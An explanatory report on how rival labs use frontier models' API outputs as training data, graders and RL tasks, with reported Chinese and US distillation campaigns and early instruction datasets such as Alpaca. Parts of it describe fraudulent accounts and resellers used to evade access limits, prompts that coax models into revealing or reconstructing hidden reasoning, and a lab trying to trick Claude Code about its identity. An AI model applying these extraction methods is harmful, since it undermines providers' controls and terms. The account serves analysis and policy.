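# Frontier Model Outputs as Training Data, Graders and Reward Signals for Rival Models

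## How one model's outputs enter another model's training

A large language model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), then picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers set those probabilities by training the model on text, and other language models now write a good part of this training text. The most useful model-written text tends to come from frontier models, the most capable of their time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google usually keep these models on their own servers and sell access through an API, an interface that lets a customer's software send a query and receive text back. The customer may be a rival developer that uses the text to train its own model.

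Training a student model on the outputs of a teacher model is usually called distillation. In *Lecture 7* of his course on post-training, the researcher Nathan Lambert distinguishes the technical meaning, training a student to match the teacher's full set of probabilities, from the colloquial one, training a weaker model on text a stronger model wrote. Even the colloquial meaning leaves out much of what a rival can do with a paid account. The rival can also have the frontier model grade its student, write exercises for it, or choose the better of two drafts. In those uses, the student may never copy a sentence the frontier model wrote.

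### The stages of training

Few developers publish how they trained a model from start to finish, but the Allen Institute for AI did. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the size and duration of each stage. In pretraining, the first stage, the larger model, with 32 billion parameters, learned to predict the next token across 5.5 trillion tokens, mostly web pages, scientific papers and code. This produced a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions. Midtraining added 100 billion tokens that the team chose for mathematics, code and question answering, and a short third stage trained the model to handle long documents.

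Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, and another model's text can enter at every stage. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to predict the tokens of example responses. Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, with the better one marked, and shifts probability towards the better response. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the update makes high-scoring attempts more likely.

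| Stage | What the student trains on | What another model can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Trillions of tokens of web pages, papers and code | Cleaned or rewritten documents; quality labels for filtering |
| Midtraining | Billions of tokens chosen for particular skills | Worked problems, instruction examples, reasoning traces |
| SFT | Prompts, each with a response to copy | The prompts and the responses |
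| Preference training | Pairs of responses with the better one marked | Either response, or the mark |
| RL | The student's own attempts, with scores | Tasks, tests, grading criteria, scores |

Most of these entry points are in training stages that use relatively little compute. Ettinger and colleagues trained the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model in about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs, and post-training took about nine of those days. In his Interconnects post *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert puts Olmo 3's SFT data at 20 billion tokens, less than half a percent of its pretraining data.

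The stages are less distinct than they were, though, and the kind of material that developers once kept for post-training can improve a model before post-training starts. Ettinger and colleagues ran an intermediate version of their midtraining mix twice with the same total number of tokens, once with instruction examples and reasoning traces (the text a model writes while working towards an answer) and once without. The run that included them averaged 50.7 on their tests for base models, against 48.8 for the run without, and 48.7 against 43.1 in mathematics. The size of the gain is only a rough estimate because it comes from a single pair of runs.

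### Four roles for an output

Suppose a lab some months behind the frontier has its own base model, enough GPUs to post-train it, and 10,000 programming problems. Every problem is stated in English, and some come with unit tests, small programs that check whether a solution works. The lab has set aside another 500 problems to measure progress. It also has an ordinary paid account with a frontier provider.

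The obvious purchase is an example to imitate. The lab sends the 10,000 statements, saves the solutions and fine-tunes its student on them.

The developer can instead buy the frontier model's judgments and train the student to score well on them. The student attempts each of the 10,000 problems eight times, and the frontier model scores all 80,000 attempts or compares two at a time and picks the better one. The frontier model contributes only a number or a single letter per judgment, and the text the student trains on is its own.

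Third, the frontier model can supply training tasks. It writes tests for problems that lack them, or harder variants of the problems, and the lab then trains the student model on these using its own machines. A test suite can be reused, so one API call can serve thousands of attempts.

Finally, the lab can pay to have the frontier model compare two candidate versions of the student. It sends the model both versions' answers to the 500 reserved problems and asks which are better. The lab uses the judgments to choose which version to keep, not as training data. Such choices add up. Ettinger and colleagues tried five candidate midtraining mixes in succession, judging them with their own test suite, and the average score rose from 49.7 for the first mix to 53.1 for the last.

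One API call can fill two of these roles. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, describes callers who ask a model to grade an answer and explain its grading in full. The response gives them both a judgment and expert reasoning that a student model can imitate.

### What the API returns and what it withholds

What the lab gets for its money is text. Two things that would help it more stay on the provider's side.

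Some newer models do not return token probabilities. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) notes that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, does not support log probabilities, the logarithms of the chances the model gave to particular tokens. Customers also cannot set its sampling temperature, which controls how varied the samples are. Google once published a guide to reading log probabilities from Gemini. When the developer J_Kvt asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* why they had disappeared, the reply on Google's forum was that 3.X models no longer return them and that this was intended.

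The other is the reasoning trace. *Thinking*, a page in Anthropic's API documentation, says that no setting returns the raw trace. Customers can request a summary written by a different model, and on several recent models a request to spell out the reasoning in the answer itself may be refused. Google also returns only summaries, and OpenAI hides its reasoning tokens. All three companies bill for the hidden tokens. OpenAI lists GPT-6.1 Sol at 10 dollars per million output tokens. If each of the follower lab's 10,000 solutions used 8,000 hidden tokens and 2,000 visible ones, the lab would pay about 1,000 dollars for output and receive a fifth of the tokens it paid for.

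When OpenAI first hid a model's reasoning, in September 2024, it gave competitive advantage as one reason. The software developer Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took this to mean that OpenAI wanted to keep other models from being trained on the reasoning. According to Lambert, some developers then tried to trick closed models into revealing their reasoning traces, and more turned to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run and which show the full trace.

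### Matching a distribution and copying a sample

Distillation in the strict sense needs the withheld probabilities. Write *x* for the prompt, *y* for a response, *V* for the vocabulary of tokens, *q* for the teacher's probabilities and *p* for the student's. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, give the loss at each position; summed over the response it is

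$$L_{\text{strict}} = -\sum_{t}\sum_{a \in V} q(a \mid x, y_{<t})\,\log p(a \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The inner sum runs over every token the teacher might have written at position *t*. SFT on text that the teacher wrote keeps only the token it did write:

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Just after `for i in` in a program, the teacher might give 70% to `range`, 20% to `enumerate` and 10% to `reversed`. With the strict loss, the student trains on all three probabilities. The loss is lowest when the student reproduces them, at about 0.80, the entropy of the teacher's distribution. In general, the strict loss equals that entropy plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from teacher to student, a measure of mismatch, and only the divergence depends on the student. A lab that buys one solution sees only `range` at this position. The SFT loss on that example falls to zero when the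 student gives `range` a probability of 1, which leaves zero for the two alternatives.

Averaged over many samples from the teacher, the SFT loss converges to the strict loss. But estimating the 70% to within about five points takes about 84 draws at that one position, and a solution has hundreds or thousands of positions. Repeated draws at one position are also possible only if the API lets the customer fix the text before it.

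This is why outsiders mostly use SFT. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) calls the insider's case white-box and the customer's black-box, and describes SFT on the teacher's responses as the typical black-box method. Lambert points out that even with full probabilities, token-by-token matching requires student and teacher to divide text into the same tokens. Rivals' models often divide it differently, though models from one lab often share a tokenizer. So a developer training a smaller version of its own flagship gets more information from it than a rival querying it from outside.

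### Why the student's own attempts matter

SFT on a teacher's solutions is off-policy, meaning the text comes from something other than the student. On-policy training uses text that the current student produced. The difference matters because a model continues from its own earlier tokens, including any mistakes. Suppose the student writes a loop with the wrong bound on the third line. The teacher's solution has the right bound, so it doesn't show how to continue after the error, and the student has to continue from a position it has never seen in training.

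Song and Zheng use a bound from imitation research to show how badly a student's errors can compound. If the student errs with a small probability ε at each step while it is on the teacher's path, its total penalty over *T* steps can exceed the teacher's by an amount of order ε*T*², because an early error can lead to errors at every later step. If the teacher can also correct the student at the positions the student reaches, the excess can fall to order ε*T*. With ε at one in ten thousand and a thousand steps, the excess is roughly 100 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. These are worst cases, and Lambert calls the application to language models more of an analogy, since their training losses compare probabilities rather than counting wrong actions.

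In on-policy distillation, the student model generates text, and the teacher model supplies the probability it assigns to each token the student chose. API customers cannot get these probabilities, so the standard on-policy methods do not work on closed models, as *SODA* (2026) notes.

Chi and colleagues trained a student on-policy using a fixed set of teacher responses. They collected GPT-5-Chat's responses to 200,000 chat prompts and trained a second model, a discriminator, to score the teacher's response above the student's. The student then trained by RL with the discriminator's score as its reward, while the discriminator kept retraining on the student's latest output. On the main test set, graded by GPT-4o, a 14-billion-parameter student went from 50.0 to 50.6 with SFT and to 52.1 with the discriminator. On a different set of instructions, SFT lowered the score from 49.1 to 48.2, and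 the discriminator raised it to 50.4. GPT-5-Chat itself scored only 51.7 on the main set, and a small student outscoring its teacher is better evidence about the grader than about the student. The discriminator's advantage over SFT is better supported, since it held for all five students and human raters mostly agreed. The method uses the same teacher responses as SFT and runs all on-policy training on the follower lab's own hardware, so the lab doesn't have to buy more responses.

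Ordinary RL depends on the student's attempts even more directly. In a common form, the student makes *n* attempts at a problem, each attempt $y_i$ gets a score $r_i$, and the update follows

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (r_i - \bar r)\,\nabla \log p(y_i \mid x), \qquad y_i \sim p$$

where $\bar r$ is the average score. If two of eight attempts pass the tests, each of the two gets a weight of +0.75 and each failure a weight of −0.25. The negative weights push probability away from mistakes the student really makes. Frontier solutions in place of the student's attempts would turn this back into imitation, with nothing to suppress those mistakes. Some methods do let a teacher write the opening of an attempt, but the bulk has to come from the student, and Interconnects notes that generating attempts takes most of the computing in RL. A lab cannot buy that part from a rival. It can buy the scores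 and the tasks, and tasks of the right difficulty are worth having: if all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, every weight is zero and the problem teaches nothing.

### Leverage and visibility

A gain in the student's score does not by itself show that the frontier model mattered. The follower lab could have bought solutions from a cheaper model, downloaded an open-weight one, or hired programmers. Leverage is the gain per frontier output, or per dollar, over the best of these substitutes:

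$$\text{leverage} = \frac{\text{score with frontier outputs} - \text{score with the best substitute}}{\text{frontier outputs used, or their cost}}$$

In a hypothetical example, the student solves 40% of the reserved problems before training, 52% after SFT on 10,000 frontier solutions, and 50% after SFT on 10,000 solutions from an open-weight model. The frontier model's contribution is then two points per 10,000 outputs, not the twelve suggested by a comparison with the untrained student. The measured contribution can depend on which substitute the frontier model is compared with. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs from 1 to more than 10 dollars and one from a model like GPT-4o less than a cent, so a frontier judge looks far cheaper than human labelers but might add little over an open-weight judge.

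Leverage can also be negative, meaning that a teacher's outputs make the student worse. Interconnects reports many such cases, and for that reason treats the number of exchanges as a crude measure of benefit. Song and Zheng describe scaling experiments in which better teachers improved a student of fixed size and training budget up to a point, then made it worse. The students in those experiments learned to match the teacher's full probabilities during pretraining, so the results apply only loosely to training on API text. They are still enough to rule out the assumption that the strongest model on sale is always the best one to buy from.

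Uses also differ in how visible they are to the provider. Providers generally forbid customers to build competing models with their outputs, but a provider sees accounts, prompts and volumes, and has to guess what happens to the text afterwards. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that every method on its list also has benign uses, which makes detection hard. The follower lab's four purchases would leave different traces. Ten thousand programming questions look like a software company's traffic, unless they arrive in a burst or ask for step-by-step reasoning every time. Requests for unit tests look even more ordinary. To grade 80,000 attempts, the lab has to send the same template repeatedly, with eight rival answers to each problem, and do so again whenever the student has changed. A provider could look for that pattern. The 500 comparisons used to choose which version of the student to keep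 would look like routine product testing.

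## What labs and governments have reported about training on rivals' outputs

Most public claims that rivals train on frontier models' outputs come from the providers, who can see the queries but not the training runs. The fullest account is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026), in which the company accused three Chinese labs of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the labs went through resellers.

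### Four campaigns against Claude

MiniMax accounts for most of that total, with more than 13 million exchanges. Anthropic says the company targeted tool coordination and agentic coding, in which a model edits files and runs programs on its own. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, collected more than 3.4 million exchanges on agents, coding, data analysis, computer use and image understanding. DeepSeek's campaign was much smaller, at over 150,000 exchanges, and covered reasoning, grading and politically sensitive questions.

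A fourth accusation followed in June. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026), a Reuters article, describes a letter that Anthropic sent to two US senators before a hearing on AI. Anthropic alleged in the letter that operators affiliated with Alibaba had collected more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5. That is about 640,000 exchanges a day, but only about 26 a day per account, which one programmer with a coding assistant could easily send. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report from the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US think tank, lists agentic reasoning, software engineering and long tasks among the reported targets. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters.

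These figures come from the accuser. Anthropic competes with all four companies, and it used the February post to argue for US limits on chip exports. It explained that it identified the first three labs by matching network addresses and request metadata, and that in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's metadata to the public profiles of senior staff. But it did not publish the underlying logs, and SCSP cautions that the counts are unverified lower bounds that cover different periods.

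Other providers have made similar complaints in less detail. OpenAI told a House committee in February that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and harvested outputs, according to the law and policy site Just Security. Lawfare cited an attack of 100,000 queries on Google's Gemini, a much smaller number than Anthropic reported.

Even if Anthropic counted correctly, exchanges are a poor unit for comparing campaigns. A grading query can take one call, while a coding agent usually calls the model again after each step, such as reading a file or running a test. If MiniMax's tasks took 50 calls each, for example, 13 million exchanges would amount to 260,000 tasks. Some of the traffic may also have been unrelated to training. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation queries with unrelated customers' requests, and Anthropic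 does not explain how it separated the two in its count.

### Answers and reasoning to imitate

Some researchers have described how they trained models on rivals' outputs, which is better evidence of imitation than provider logs. For a November 2026 article, published as AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. These records describe researchers having US models answer questions, write code and solve hard problems, companies building software to automate the collection, and specialist workers preparing the results for training. An earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, published as AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), found military researchers training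 Chinese models on outputs from OpenAI and Anthropic models.

Researchers know what they used the outputs for, but their papers do not show what went into a company's flagship model.

One of the Reuters examples comes from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. In *O1 Replication Journey*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2024) selected about 5,000 answers to mathematics problems from OpenAI's reasoning model o1 and had the cheaper GPT-4o mini translate them into Chinese. They then fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on the resulting 10,750 examples in both languages. The model's score rose from 77.2 to 87.2 on one test of general helpfulness, although all the training examples were mathematics problems. Its score fell from 69.1 to 62.7 on a test of general factual knowledge in Chinese.

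Huang and colleagues trained a second student, starting from a mathematics model, on tens of thousands of samples. It solved 13 of the 30 problems in a US high-school mathematics contest, compared with 12 for OpenAI's o1-preview and 21 for o1-mini. They present this as surpassing o1-preview, though a margin of one problem in 30 could easily be due to chance. They did not report results with a different teacher, so it remains unknown how much more OpenAI's outputs helped than another model's would have. They say in a footnote that they will not fully disclose the distillation, citing OpenAI's terms of use.

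The other two examples involve companies. In an April 2025 paper, Alibaba researchers had GPT-4 and GPT-4o generate training material in languages other than Chinese, and they refined and scored the responses before training smaller Qwen models on them. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the food-delivery company Meituan reported that they had used GPT-4o to write plans for dividing programming problems among several AI agents, and had trained a smaller model to do this planning. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction is economic, because the team pays for the answer to a hard question once and can reuse it for training.

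Several labs also seem to have tried to recover the reasoning that providers hide. *O1 Replication Journey* mentions that this took careful prompting with o1, and a survey from the same period, *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024), explains that the team had o1-mini expand the summary that OpenAI shows. Anthropic reports a similar approach by DeepSeek, whose prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished response and write it out step by step. Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's traces in a later phase of its campaign. Such prompts produce new text about how one might reach the answer, which need not match the hidden trace, but a student model can still learn from it.

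DeepSeek also had Claude write inoffensive alternatives to politically sensitive queries, such as questions about dissidents or party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek was probably trying to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics, which Claude itself does not do.

When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours, which suggests how much a lab can value training on the newest model's outputs. Ordinary programmers also switch quickly, so the move alone is weak evidence that MiniMax was using the outputs for training. But Anthropic was watching the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and says the campaign's timing fit MiniMax's public product roadmap.

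### Grades and practice tasks

The clearest report of a rival collecting a model's judgments is Anthropic's account of DeepSeek, whose queries to Claude included grading tasks based on rubrics, which are written lists of criteria for marking a response. Anthropic concluded that Claude was serving as a reward model, a model whose scores another model trains on in RL. That is plausible, but a lab could send the same queries to filter examples for SFT or to compare two versions of its model. Anthropic also gives no breakdown of the 150,000 exchanges, so the share that involved grading is unknown, and even a large share would not show that the grades improved a DeepSeek model.

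According to *Scaling of Search and Learning*, the Shanghai Jiao Tong group had already used OpenAI models in a supporting role before the project with 5,000 answers. GPT-4 refined parts of solutions that the group's own search had found, and o1-mini labeled individual reasoning steps to train a process reward model, which scores a solution step by step. The reward model trained on o1-mini's labels beat one trained on labels from Math-Shepherd, a method that rates a step by how often attempts continuing from it reach the right answer. Math-Shepherd needs no frontier model, so the comparison offers some evidence about leverage, but only for one task and one teacher model.

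Labs and governments have reported less about practice tasks. Anthropic writes that the labs wanted either good responses to train on directly or "tens of thousands of unique tasks" for RL. It does not say which labs used its models to write tasks, or give an example of a query that asked for them.

### Training stages in the US advisory

The US government first made its general charge in April 2026, in a memo by the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios that Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes. Detailed allegations came on September 8 in NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory from the signals-intelligence agency, the civilian cybersecurity agency and the federal police. The agencies accuse six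 companies of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. For five of the six, they list these student models and uses:

| Company | Student models | Training stages | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | R1, V3 | SFT | Writing from reasoning drafts, agent functions, question answering, legal work |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2, Kimi K3 | SFT, RL | Software engineering, mathematics |
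| Alibaba | Qwen family | SFT, RL | Software engineering, customer-service dialogue, image and character creation |
| MiniMax | M2 | SFT, RL | Reasoning, software engineering |
| StepFun | Step 4 | None given | Coding, agent functions |

The sixth company, Z.AI, took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to develop its models' reasoning, according to the summary in SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

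All the stages in the table belong to post-training. The agencies don't specify whether "RL" means that the US model scored attempts, wrote tasks or supplied solutions for the student model to copy before its own RL began. Their entry for DeepSeek doesn't mention RL, although DeepSeek is the only company that Anthropic accused of using Claude as a reward model. The two accounts may be based on different traffic.

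The dates for DeepSeek are also puzzling. The agencies write that it used 12 US models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and at least eight of the 12 US models came out after R1. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025, after the stated period. The agencies may mean the updates that DeepSeek kept releasing under both names through 2025. Either way, the list is weak evidence about how DeepSeek trained the original R1, which made the company famous.

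In a statement reproduced in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, DeepSeek describes the training data of V3-Base, the model before post-training, as plain web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data. The statement doesn't cover post-training, so DeepSeek could have used a rival's outputs for SFT or RL without contradicting it.

Some entries in the advisory do not fit the idea of extracting a proprietary model's skills. Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released under a permissive license. The agencies also report that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to write and analyze its internal software. That may break Anthropic's rules, but engineers can use a coding agent this way without training a model on its responses. MiniMax also tried to trick Claude Code into treating itself as a MiniMax product, possibly because a model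 trained on transcripts in which the assistant calls itself Claude may start calling itself Claude too.

The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "core" of the companies' AI development. Establishing this would require knowing how much worse the models would be without the outputs, which volume alone does not show. A US official told Reuters anonymously that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. But two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations, also speaking anonymously, called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

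China's government rejects the charge. Its embassy called the April memo "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that an embassy spokesman dismissed the September advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development, and that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment. When US Commerce Department officials raised the issue in Chengdu in July, Chinese regulators defended distillation as a standard technique and were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but promised nothing concrete, according to a US official. The agencies also write that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld notes that this is an inference and that they present no direct evidence for it.

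In July the US administration accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) quotes Kratsios calling legitimate distillation vital to open innovation, but he objected to its large-scale, covert use.

### American developers

Researchers in the United States were training on OpenAI's outputs well before these disputes. Huang and colleagues cite two projects from 2023: Alpaca, a set of instruction examples generated by GPT-3.5, and Phi-1, a small programming model trained partly on text that GPT-3.5 wrote. Neither was clearly the work of a rival, since Alpaca came from Stanford and Phi-1 came from Microsoft, which was OpenAI's main investor.

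xAI, the developer of the Grok models, is a direct competitor, and the evidence about it comes from its founder's own testimony. On April 30, 2026, Elon Musk was on the witness stand in his lawsuit against OpenAI when its lawyer asked whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's models. WIRED's *Elon Musk Seemingly Admits xAI Has Used OpenAI’s Models to Train Its Own* gives the exchange. Musk first answered that AI companies generally do this, and when the lawyer took that as a yes, he replied, "Partly." Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026) called it perhaps the trial's biggest revelation so far. As an admission under oath, it is stronger evidence that the practice took place than any provider's count, but it gives no indication of how many outputs xAI used, or at what stage. His remark about other companies carries less weight, since it also served to excuse his own.

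The lawyer then asked whether xAI had used OpenAI's technology in any way in its development. Musk answered that it is standard practice "to use other AIs to validate your AI". He may have meant running the same tests on both companies' models or having an OpenAI model judge Grok's answers.

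## Instruction data written by proprietary chatbots

The most direct way to use another company's chatbot for training data is to have it write both requests and answers for a new model to imitate, as Stanford's Alpaca project did in 2023. OpenAI had hired people to write these examples for its early assistants. Academic groups then found that a language model could write nearly all such examples for a few hundred dollars.

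### From 175 tasks to 52,000

Alpaca's method came from *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022). The team wrote 175 seed tasks by hand, each with one worked example, and used GPT-3, an OpenAI base model, to generate more. They sampled eight existing instructions, six written by people and two generated earlier by GPT-3, and put them in a numbered list under the line "Come up with a series of tasks". GPT-3 then continued the list from number nine.

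A new instruction joined the pool only if it differed enough from every instruction already there. The team measured this with ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, gaps allowed. In its usual form, for texts of *m* and *n* words with a shared sequence of length ℓ, it is

$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2\ell}{m+n}$$

The filter compared instructions by their wording, with a cutoff of 0.7, so it missed tasks repeated in different words. One seed task was "Rank these countries by their population". The instruction "Rank these countries by their area" would share five of its six words, score 0.83 and be removed. "List these nations from most to least populous" would score 0.14 and stay, although it is the same task.

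GPT-3 then wrote an input and an answer for each instruction. Writing the input first gave lopsided data for classification tasks. When the task was to detect grammar errors, for example, GPT-3 mostly wrote grammatical sentences. So for classification tasks, the team had it choose the label first and then write an input to match. Simple rules then removed duplicates, identical inputs with conflicting answers, and outputs that only repeated the input. The final dataset had 52,445 instructions with 82,439 worked examples and cost about $600.

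One of the researchers checked 200 of the generated examples and found that 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of the answers were acceptable. Even so, fine-tuning GPT-3 on this data raised its score on unseen tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, close to the 40.8 of an OpenAI model trained with human annotations. Before fine-tuning, GPT-3 tended to ramble and repeat itself without stopping. Because the data was so noisy, GPT-3 probably learned more from it about what an answer looks like than about the subjects.

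In that experiment, GPT-3 was both teacher and student. Wang and colleagues also had a stronger OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, write new answers to the same instructions. GPT-3 did 10% better in human ratings when trained on those answers than when trained on its own, an early measurement of how much a stronger model's output adds. The gains from adding more instructions had almost leveled off by 16,000, and LIMA, a 2023 project, used only 1,000 carefully chosen examples.

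Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, started from the same 175 seed tasks and had text-davinci-003 write the rest. They paid less than 500 dollars for 52,000 examples, or about a cent each. Fine-tuning Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model took three hours on eight GPUs and cost less than 100 dollars. Five of the authors then did a blind comparison of Alpaca's and text-davinci-003's answers to everyday requests, such as writing emails and social media posts, and Alpaca won 90 comparisons to 89. Alpaca was less reliable on facts. It gave Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, which stopped being true in 1974.

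### Real users, harder requests and fuller answers

Other groups kept the SFT step but changed where the requests and answers came from. LMSYS trained *Vicuna* (2023) on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had posted on the website ShareGPT. They included real people's requests and follow-up questions, and LMSYS did not have to buy the answers from OpenAI. Training the 13-billion-parameter version cost about $300. GPT-4 graded the answers to 80 questions and gave Vicuna 92% of ChatGPT's total score. LMSYS called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific" and warned that Vicuna was poor at reasoning and mathematics and could get facts wrong.

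Real users mostly ask easy things, though. *WizardLM* (2023) introduced Evol-Instruct, a way to make requests harder. The team started with Alpaca's 52,000 instructions and had ChatGPT rewrite them in four rounds. In each round, ChatGPT changed each instruction in one of six randomly chosen ways, such as adding a constraint, requiring more reasoning steps, or inventing a rarer request in the same field. The team made each step only slightly harder because they thought a set full of extremely complex requests would make the student generalize worse. ChatGPT also answered each new instruction and checked whether the rewrite added anything to the original. The team threw out rewrites that failed this check or drew a short reply containing "sorry". The process took 624,000 API calls and produced 250,000 instructions.

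For a fair comparison with Vicuna's data, the *WizardLM* team trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on a sample of 70,000 examples. Human judges preferred its answers to Vicuna's more often than the reverse, by 12.4 percentage points on the team's own test and 3.8 points on Vicuna's. ChatGPT had written the answers in both datasets, so most of the difference presumably came from the requests. The 3.8 is the safer estimate, because the team built its own test to include more hard requests, the kind its method produces.

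Microsoft's Orca, also from 2023, prompted ChatGPT and GPT-4 to think step by step or to explain themselves as if to a child, then trained a 13-billion-parameter student on millions of the resulting explanations. Unlike ordinary answers, these explanations gave the student intermediate steps to copy as well as a conclusion.

### Style without knowledge

By spring 2023, many people in the industry believed that imitation would soon leave closed models with no advantage. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested this with base models of 1.5 billion to 13 billion parameters and 0.3 million to 150 million tokens of imitation data. Its broad dataset combined ShareGPT conversations, a public research collection and chats from Discord servers.

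About 70 crowd workers compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, and rated roughly 70% of the students' answers as equal or better. The prompts included no programming, because the researchers didn't expect crowd workers to judge code reliably. On benchmarks of academic knowledge, short factual questions and programming, however, the broad dataset brought no improvement over the base model and sometimes made it worse. Using a larger base model improved the results, but adding more of the data did not.

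The students had picked up ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model also did so 13% of the time and the student trained on 150 million tokens did so 81% of the time, compared with 83% for a second sample from ChatGPT itself. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 99% after training on only 20 million tokens. One student explained a machine-learning method in the same layout as ChatGPT, with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but the content was completely wrong.

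Almost every answer repeats the chatbot's tone and layout, so the model gets far more training on these than on any particular fact, which may appear once or never. LMSYS puts LLaMA's pretraining data at a trillion tokens, more than 6,000 times the largest imitation set. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning on so little data mainly helps a model express what it learned in pretraining. Fine-tuning can also in effect teach the student model to guess, because it trains the student to state facts from the teacher's answers even if the student never learned them.

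Narrow imitation worked much better. The researchers had ChatGPT write 6,000 short trivia questions with answers, in the style of a benchmark called Natural Questions. Training on these raised the 13-billion-parameter model's score on that benchmark from 20 to 27, whereas the broad dataset had lowered it to 15. ChatGPT scored 31. Some of the difference may reflect answer style rather than knowledge, because the benchmark counts only exact matches. A model trained to answer in a few words will score higher than one trained to chat, even if both answers contain the same facts.

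Developers have since built datasets far larger than 150 million tokens of ordinary chat. Lambert puts OpenThoughts 3, a public reasoning dataset from 2025, at about 10 billion tokens. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a supervised fine-tuning dataset of 871,000 samples and 7.23 billion tokens. Its samples average over 8,000 tokens each, compared with about 200 for Alpaca's.

Longer, more targeted text can also raise scores that chat data did not improve. Ettinger and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini write out reasoning for mathematics and programming tasks requiring skills such as backtracking and self-checking. In a short midtraining run, adding this text raised scores by about 14 points on both a mathematics test and HumanEval, the programming test that Gudibande and colleagues had used. The comparison run already had a strong mix of mathematics and code, but no run used an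 open-weight teacher, so the gain can't be credited to OpenAI's models in particular.

The claim that fine-tuning mostly draws out existing knowledge has held up better. When Ettinger and colleagues added up to 100,000 examples of following precise instructions to a small SFT mix, the score on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, rose from 52.4 to 64.1, even though such examples contain few of the facts on the exam. Imitation also stops helping at some point. Further SFT on reasoning traces from Alibaba's Qwen3 32B lowered one student model's average score from 70.3 to 64.5, although Qwen3 32B itself scored 83.2.

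### Rewriting, translating and filling gaps

According to Interconnects, most distillation today processes and refines existing data, using many model tokens to get a few good training tokens. Price limits how much of this work a lab can give to a frontier model. OpenAI charges $10 per million output tokens for GPT-6.1 Sol. Excluding input charges, rewriting a trillion tokens of web text at that rate would cost $10 million, while rewriting 850 million tokens would cost $8,500.

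In *Building a Strong Instruction Language Model for a Less-Resourced Language*, Vreš, Arčon and colleagues (2026) adapted Google's open-weight Gemma 3 to Slovene. They used their own older model to translate English Wikipedia, and open-weight models to read scanned books and theses, because commercial models were not feasible for that volume and raised privacy problems. They reserved Gemini 2.5 Flash for translating mathematics, science and programming examples, and trained on 30,000 of its translations.

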